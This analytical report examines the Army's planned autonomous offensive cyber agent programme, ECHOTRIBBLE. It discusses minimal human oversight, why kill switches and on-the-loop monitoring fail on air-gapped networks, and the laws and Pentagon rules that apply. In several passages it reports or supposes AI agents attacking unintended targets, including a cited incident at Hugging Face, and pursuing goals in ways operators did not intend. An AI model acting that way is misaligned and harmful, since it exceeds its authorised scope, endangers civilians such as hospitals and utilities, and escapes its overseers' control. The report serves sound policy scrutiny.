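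No news outlet had reported a contract or a prototype for ECHOTRIBBLE by early December. The Army may have signed a contract without announcing it, as it has reasons to keep an offensive programme quiet. The public evidence shows that the Army has a plan and has chosen a supplier, but not that the software exists.

### Minimal oversight and the human in the loop

Four days after the assessors made their choice, Eubank told the AUSA meeting that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop", Ceder reported. That can be true even though ARCYBER has asked for software that needs little oversight, because "right now" excludes a programme that isn't in use. However, Eubank describes agents that start under tight control and are given more freedom as they learn, while ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements call for a great deal of freedom from the start. ARCYBER could still test the prototype under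 close supervision before allowing that freedom.

"Minimal" could also mean that an officer chooses the target, sets the triggers and authorises the mission, after which the software acts alone. This would be the fourth of Annett and Giordano's five levels of autonomy, at which people set the limits beforehand. Eubank might even say it has a human in the loop if he uses the term loosely, though nobody would approve each action.

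On-the-loop control would be difficult too. Stanciuc quotes a requirement that the software work in "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems". An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks, so a supervisor at Fort Gordon could not watch or stop an agent running on one. The master kill switch the Army wants for Project Griffin would not work without a way to send the signal to the agent.

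ARCYBER's parent command has said it won't do some of this. Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, promised in April never to unleash a tool with no human in the loop. But according to Axios, he also said during a panel that part of the military's purpose is to be "a little bit more dangerous". CFIC's event on software with minimal oversight took place eight weeks after Axios published these remarks. Whether ECHOTRIBBLE would break Novotny's promise depends on how much a person has to decide before the agent starts, which ARCYBER has not explained.

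There is no public evidence that Task Force Lexington is involved in ECHOTRIBBLE. Eubank introduced the task force two months after companies heard about ECHOTRIBBLE in the same city, but accounts of his remarks don't mention the programme. The task force builds its own agents, whereas a company will supply ECHOTRIBBLE. The task force's exploitation analyst agents could be useful for attacks on adversaries, but that doesn't show a link between the two projects. The task force's record of agents that haven't strayed is therefore little help in predicting how ECHOTRIBBLE would behave.

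Less oversight could also make the attacks less effective. Researchers at the Army Cyber Institute think human direction makes up for an attacking agent's weaknesses, and ECHOTRIBBLE would remove much of that direction.

### The danger of hitting the wrong system

Critics mainly worry that such agents would attack systems nobody meant them to attack. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI "a mandate to 'neutralize threats' is incredibly dangerous". Krueger said AI systems have already knowingly attacked unintended targets. Krueger founded Evitable, an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, and so would probably oppose ECHOTRIBBLE even with better safeguards. But Krueger is right that such attacks have already happened, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

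ARCYBER's agents would have a specific target, whereas the agents in that incident had no orders to attack a company. This difference doesn't make ECHOTRIBBLE clearly safer, because an attack agent breaks into computers as part of its job. A monitoring program can raise an alarm whenever an office agent breaks into a computer, since it should never do so, but with an attack agent the program has to determine whether each computer was the right one.

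Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant and used to work on cybersecurity for the US government, worries about the damage an agent could do on the way to its target. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" An adversary might attack from hijacked computers at an American water utility, and an agent sent to stop the attack could shut down the utility along with those computers. Anderson also worries about small businesses and law firms, many of which have no security staff to notice the problem or repair the damage.

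A human operator who found the adversary's software on a utility's machine would probably stop and call someone. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at RAND, a research institute, doubts that an agent would do the same. He said today's public AI models lack the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. If the software around the model is poorly built, he thinks there is a real chance that the agent will pursue its goal in ways its operators didn't intend.

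The agent would need a very low error rate if it had no connection to an analyst. Suppose it examines 500 computers to find one target and mistakes 1% of the others for it. It will attack about five wrong computers as well as the right one. An analyst who spent ten minutes checking each of the six candidates would take an hour and might prevent all five mistakes. Without that check, an agent with an error rate of 0.01% would still attack a wrong computer in about one mission out of 20.

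The Army could measure that rate on practice networks that contain hospitals, utilities and other forbidden targets next to the permitted one. The results would be less reliable for a foreign network that nobody in the Army has seen inside, and air-gapped networks are the hardest to see inside.

ARCYBER did not answer Biddle's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. The closest thing to an official reply is a more general comment Novotny made to Axios in April. If the command trained a model to hack a whole country, he said, "we know going in about hospitals, schools and so on". He argued that existing military rules cover the danger and that the command would test whether a model followed them. The law does restrict attacks on civilian systems, but an agent could still attack a hospital if it failed to recognise it as one.

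### The case for building it

The best military argument for ECHOTRIBBLE is that some targets can't be reached by remote control. An adversary may keep an important weapons system off the internet, or disconnect it when a war starts, and then nobody can approve an agent's actions one at a time. The Army would have to use an agent that acts on its own, attack some other way, or leave the target alone. An agent that disables the system for a day might kill fewer people than a missile would, even with some risk that it attacks the wrong computer.

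The argument that agents must act alone because they have no connection doesn't apply to everything the Army asked for. Cloud systems are usually online, so an agent that has reached one may be able to ask for permission. Asking could reveal or delay the agent, but that is a weaker reason for autonomy than having no connection. The Army could require a person's approval wherever a connection exists and allow full autonomy only for the few targets without one.

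The case also rests on speed and numbers. Kott (2018), of the Army Research Laboratory, predicted in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* that autonomous agents would "by necessity" become the main cyber fighters on the battlefield, though he meant agents for defence. Lt. Gen. Lori Reynolds, a former head of the Marine Corps' cyber command, said in April that AI would strain "persistent engagement", the US practice of constantly confronting adversaries in cyberspace. According to Axios, the military designed this practice for a small number of skilled opponents. If AI enables many more groups to attack, there won't be enough human operators to confront them all.

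Adversaries are also building such agents, or soon could be. Dotterrer and colleagues date the first documented autonomous cyber attack to September 2025 and think it turned a research capability into a real threat. In *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the AI security company Irregular agrees that states can already use agents in live operations, but says the agents are still rough enough that their failures are visible. Eubank told reporters in April that new AI tools could attack weaknesses faster than people could fix them. Breaking Defense described these tools as working with "minimal human oversight", a phrase CFIC later used for what ARCYBER wanted to buy.

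An adversary's agents are a good reason to build faster defences, such as Project Griffin, but they don't by themselves justify an autonomous weapon. ECHOTRIBBLE would protect the Army's network only by stopping attacks at their source or deterring them. To stop an attack at its source, an agent has to find the computers behind it, and attackers often work through machines that belong to someone else. The missions with the strongest defensive justification are therefore the ones most likely to endanger Anderson's water utility.

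ECHOTRIBBLE also fits the Pentagon's wider plans. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September, in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, that officials had previewed a strategy built around offensive operations, adopting AI and closer ties with industry. The programme combines all three, so it is likely to have Pentagon support even if the first prototype is late.

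## Which laws and Pentagon rules apply?

Several rules apply to ARCYBER's agents, though the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not. US law restricts who can order an operation on a foreign network, a presidential memorandum requires the military to be able to control its AI, and the law of armed conflict applies when an agent is used in a war. As far as the public texts show, none of these rules requires a person to approve each of an agent's actions.

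### The weapons directive leaves out cyberspace

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the rules for weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human involvement. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The 2012 version also exempted cyber weapons and did not require a "human in the loop" even for the weapons it covered, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The current version calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is therefore not the source of Eubank's promise to keep a person in the loop.

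The exclusion makes little difference to the agents on a Cyber Protection Team or to IRON, the automated response system in Project Griffin. They are not weapons, and the directive separately excludes systems that are not weapons. It matters much more for ECHOTRIBBLE, ARCYBER's planned attack software, which would probably count as an autonomous weapon if the directive covered cyberspace. ARCYBER would then face these requirements:

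- *Senior approval, twice.* Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve the software before formal development and again before its first use.
- *Realistic tests.* The Army would have to test it against an adversary that adapts and takes countermeasures.
- *Limits on time and place.* The software would have to finish its attack within the period and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. On a network with no outside connection it couldn't ask, so it would have to stop.
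- *A new review after major changes.* If the software's algorithms, missions or targets changed substantially, the senior officials would have to approve it again. An agent that keeps learning could need this repeatedly.

Even if the Pentagon deleted the exclusion, ECHOTRIBBLE might not need the senior approvals. The directive waives them for weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, if they comply with a separate policy on non-lethal weapons. Software that switches off a server might qualify, though it would still need the tests.

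The directive gives no reason for leaving out cyberspace. One likely reason is that operations on foreign networks already have their own approval process. But that process is for deciding whether to carry out an operation, which is a different question from whether the software is reliable enough to do it.

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the directive reproduces, apply more broadly, to the department's AI in general. The defence secretary adopted them in 2020. The last principle requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

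### The revision Trump ordered

In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, which put the deadline in September at the latest. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and urged the Pentagon to clarify how its definitions apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. There was no public sign of a new text by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing it, so the exclusion could already have changed.

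The memorandum is more important for ARCYBER than the directive because it covers all AI in national security, including AI used in cyberspace. The military must ensure that its AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllable means people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct problems as needed.

IRON's kill switch and undo function would help it meet this standard. ECHOTRIBBLE would have more difficulty, since nobody could watch or correct an agent on a disconnected network. ARCYBER might argue that a timer that shuts the agent down is enough, because the definition doesn't require monitoring to be continuous.

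Commanders also remain responsible for ensuring that AI use respects the Constitution and Americans' privacy and civil liberties. For example, an agent that searches network logs can read soldiers' private messages, and its commander would be responsible for that. This rule gives outside support to part of Eubank's position that people, not agents, are responsible for risk.

In the memorandum, Trump wants the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", whereas Eubank has avoided commercial frontier models. That doesn't necessarily break the policy, which also allows open-source AI and, where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, AI that agencies build themselves. But Eubank's main reasons were cost and governance, and a superior who wanted him to use frontier models could cite the memorandum.

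Outsiders can do little to enforce these rules. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone could use to sue the government. It places accountability in the military chain of command instead of with external regulators, according to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's analysis, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Trump also ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems, standard methods for testing such AI, and a classified annex, so the most detailed rules for agents may be in documents the public can't read.

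### Who can authorise an operation

Authority over the Pentagon's own network stays inside the department. Federal information security law makes the secretary responsible for the security of the department's systems. U.S. Cyber Command directs the defence of the network through the DoD Cyber Defense Command, and ARCYBER defends the Army's part. Officers in this chain can let an agent isolate a laptop without asking the White House or Congress. It is unclear how junior an officer could give that permission.

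Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, is not in that chain. She told Congress in *On CYBERCOM Posture* (Sutton, 2026) that she supervises cyber policy and matters such as the readiness and equipment of cyber forces, but does not direct their operations, so she could write a policy on agents but could not order an agent to attack.

The authority to operate on foreign networks comes from the president and the defence secretary. Section 394 of Title 10, the part of US law that covers the armed forces, allows the secretary to conduct military cyber operations, including secret ones, "when appropriately authorized". In 2018, Congress classified such secret operations as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the covert action rules that require a written finding from the president for each operation. In September 2026, Sutton said that requests for cyber operations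 far exceeded what the force could supply (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

The approval process for these operations, set out in a 2018 presidential memorandum called NSPM-13, is classified, so the public can't tell which operations a commander may approve alone and which must go to the secretary or the president. ARCYBER can't decide by itself to attack a foreign network, but it may receive permission for a whole campaign, and an agent could then make many choices within that campaign.

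A single command can take an agent from one kind of authority to the other. Suppose an agent at an Army base discovers that stolen files are going to a rented server in another country. It can block the server's address at the base's firewall, which is defence of the Army's own network. If it logs in to the server with a password from the intruder's files and deletes the stolen copies, it is operating on someone else's network. The purpose is still defensive, but the base commander's permission is no longer enough. ARCYBER should prevent its defensive agents from logging in to any computer outside the Army's network, rather than just instructing them not to.

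### When an agent chooses its own path to a target

The law of armed conflict applies to an agent's operation only if there is an armed conflict. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), by Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, professors at the Netherlands Defence Academy, suggests that most offensive cyber operations take place in peacetime. Human rights law and other international rules govern peacetime operations.

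The next question is whether the operation is an "attack". In law, this means an act of violence that can be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Governments disagree about whether this includes shutting down a computer without breaking it, and whether data is an object. If the operation is an attack, four duties apply:

- *Distinction*: the attacker may aim only at military targets.
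- *Proportionality*: the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
- *Precautions*: the people who plan the attack must verify the target and do what is feasible to spare civilians.
- *Legal review*: the military must check that a new weapon is lawful before using it.

Pouw and Pijpers take these duties from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified. But the US government accepts distinction and proportionality as binding, and Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

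An agent that finds its own way to a target makes these duties harder to carry out. Precautions are the job of "those who plan and decide upon an attack", but the agent chooses which computers to pass through after they have finished. If it crashes a clinic's server on the way, nobody will have weighed that harm. Legal review is also harder because an agent that adapts may behave differently after lawyers have approved it. ARCYBER could freeze the agent's model and memory after the review, or repeat the review after each significant change.

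Two invented examples show how much depends on the orders people give. Both take place during a war.

**This hypothetical operation would probably comply with the laws and Pentagon rules.** Intelligence staff confirm that an enemy air-defence unit runs its radar on a closed network with no civilian users. A commander orders an agent to disable the radar's display software for six hours. The agent can choose any route inside that network, but it must match the radar's serial number before acting and stop if it finds a connection to another network. Lawyers have reviewed this version of the agent, and the Army has tested it on a copy of the radar. The planners have verified that the target is military, expect no harm to civilians, and have chosen a temporary effect.

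**An unlawful operation.** A commander orders the same agent to erase every computer that regularly contacts the enemy's headquarters. One of the computers belongs to a civilian hospital that sends the headquarters lists of wounded soldiers. The agent erases it, and doctors lose the records they need to treat patients. The order fails the test of distinction because contact with a headquarters doesn't make a computer a military target. It also fails the test of precautions because nobody checked what the computers were for. The agent did what the commander ordered, so a more accurate agent would not have made the operation lawful.

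ECHOTRIBBLE's "predefined triggers" could resemble either order. Lawyers would need to review the triggers for each mission as well as the software.

Pouw and Pijpers argue that AI is not the source of most of these problems, because the legal terms were already vague, soldiers and civilians already shared servers, and AI in drones raises similar questions. A human operator working without the agent would still not know whether a shared server is a lawful target. But the operator can stop at a clinic's server and ask a lawyer, whereas an agent works so fast that it may have moved on before anyone knows the server exists.

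Pouw and Pijpers also imagine two allies that release the same autonomous malware, which disables military systems and severely harms civilians as the effects spread. One ally considers this an attack and applies all the rules, but the other doesn't because nothing was physically destroyed. They warn that governments may design operations to stay just below the threshold for an attack. This complicates the case for ECHOTRIBBLE's temporary effects, which might let a government claim that the strictest rules don't apply.

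### What the 2026 strategies add

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 names two agent projects, neither of which is an ARCYBER project. Agent Network is for battle management and decision support, and Enterprise Agents is for office work. In April, Sutton summarised the strategy's aim as bringing frontier AI into "every mission area". She told Congress that in the cyber force, AI would automate work in "lower risk areas" so that people could concentrate on specialised skills. ARCYBER's analyst agents fit that description well, but an autonomous attack on a foreign network does not.

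The Pentagon planned a separate cyber strategy for early September, its first since 2023. According to DiMolfetta, a contractor's job advertisement described an action plan for it with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort, and Sutton had promised a "clear and specific vision" for AI in the cyber force. There was no public sign of the strategy by early December, so outsiders can't tell whether it mentions agents.

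CYBERCOM 2.0, the reorganisation of the cyber force, is further along. Hegseth presented it in August as the largest change to U.S. Cyber Command in more than 16 years, according to *Hegseth's Cybercom 2.0* (2026). The Department of War's public summary covers recruiting, training and careers. It describes AI as a specialism for people to learn and does not mention AI agents. But the reorganisation also creates a Cyber Innovation Warfare Center to develop technology, tactics, procedures and doctrine. The center would be well placed to write common rules for agents, if the Pentagon wants them.

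Sutton said the technology would be here "long before" the procedures and policy guidance for using it, according to GovCIO Media's *CYBERCOM 2.0 Seeks to ‘Deny Adversaries Freedom of Maneuver’*. At an August conference covered by AFCEA, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said of letting Project Griffin's agents respond autonomously, "I know there's different levels of policy and legal questions around that." He didn't say what the questions were. The Army published its request for the system the next day, so it began buying before it had publicly answered them.

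### What Congress requires

Congress has mostly asked to be informed about cyber operations and weapons. Under section 395 of Title 10, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations, such as those likely to cause unintended damage in a country that US forces are not openly fighting. Section 396 requires quarterly reports on legal reviews of cyber weapons, and notice within 48 hours of the military using one. These duties would apply to ECHOTRIBBLE if the Army used it as a weapon, but not to an agent that searches the Army's own logs.

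Recent defence authorisation acts, the yearly laws that set military policy, require reports on autonomous weapons. The act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify congressional committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, so Congress should learn about a revised exclusion even if the public doesn't. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on lethal autonomous weapons. Those reports would probably leave out software that only disables computers.

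Some senators want to go further. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the next defence bill to ensure that people keep authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate committee's approval of such rules in July. A committee's version of a bill is not law, and Congress often changes it before the final vote. The word "lethal" would also limit the provision's effect on ARCYBER. The provision could matter if an agent attacked a dam or a hospital's power supply, but it would hardly matter if an agent isolated a laptop.

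### Which limits ARCYBER could lift

The table separates ARCYBER's own limits from those that others have set.

| Limit | Who set it | Could ARCYBER lift it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A person in the loop for all agents' work | ARCYBER | Yes |
| Training in a sandbox and a qualification record for each agent | ARCYBER | Yes |
| The governance board's approval before an agent works unsupervised | ARCYBER | Yes |
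| No commercial frontier models | ARCYBER | Yes |
| No tool without any human control | U.S. Cyber Command, in a public statement | No, but its parent command could |
| AI that people can monitor and correct | The president | No |
| Authorisation for operations on foreign networks | Congress, the president and the defence secretary | No |
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions in war | International law | No |
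| Legal review of weapons | The Pentagon | No |
| Notice to Congress of sensitive operations and cyber weapons | Congress | No |

Laws and Pentagon rules impose the strongest duties on ARCYBER when it attacks foreign networks. On the Army's own network, ARCYBER itself sets almost all the rules for how closely people supervise an agent. If Eubank or a successor let agents isolate computers without human approval, no published rule would clearly forbid it, provided people could still monitor the agents and reverse their mistakes. None of the reporting duties described here would require ARCYBER to tell Congress or the public about the change.
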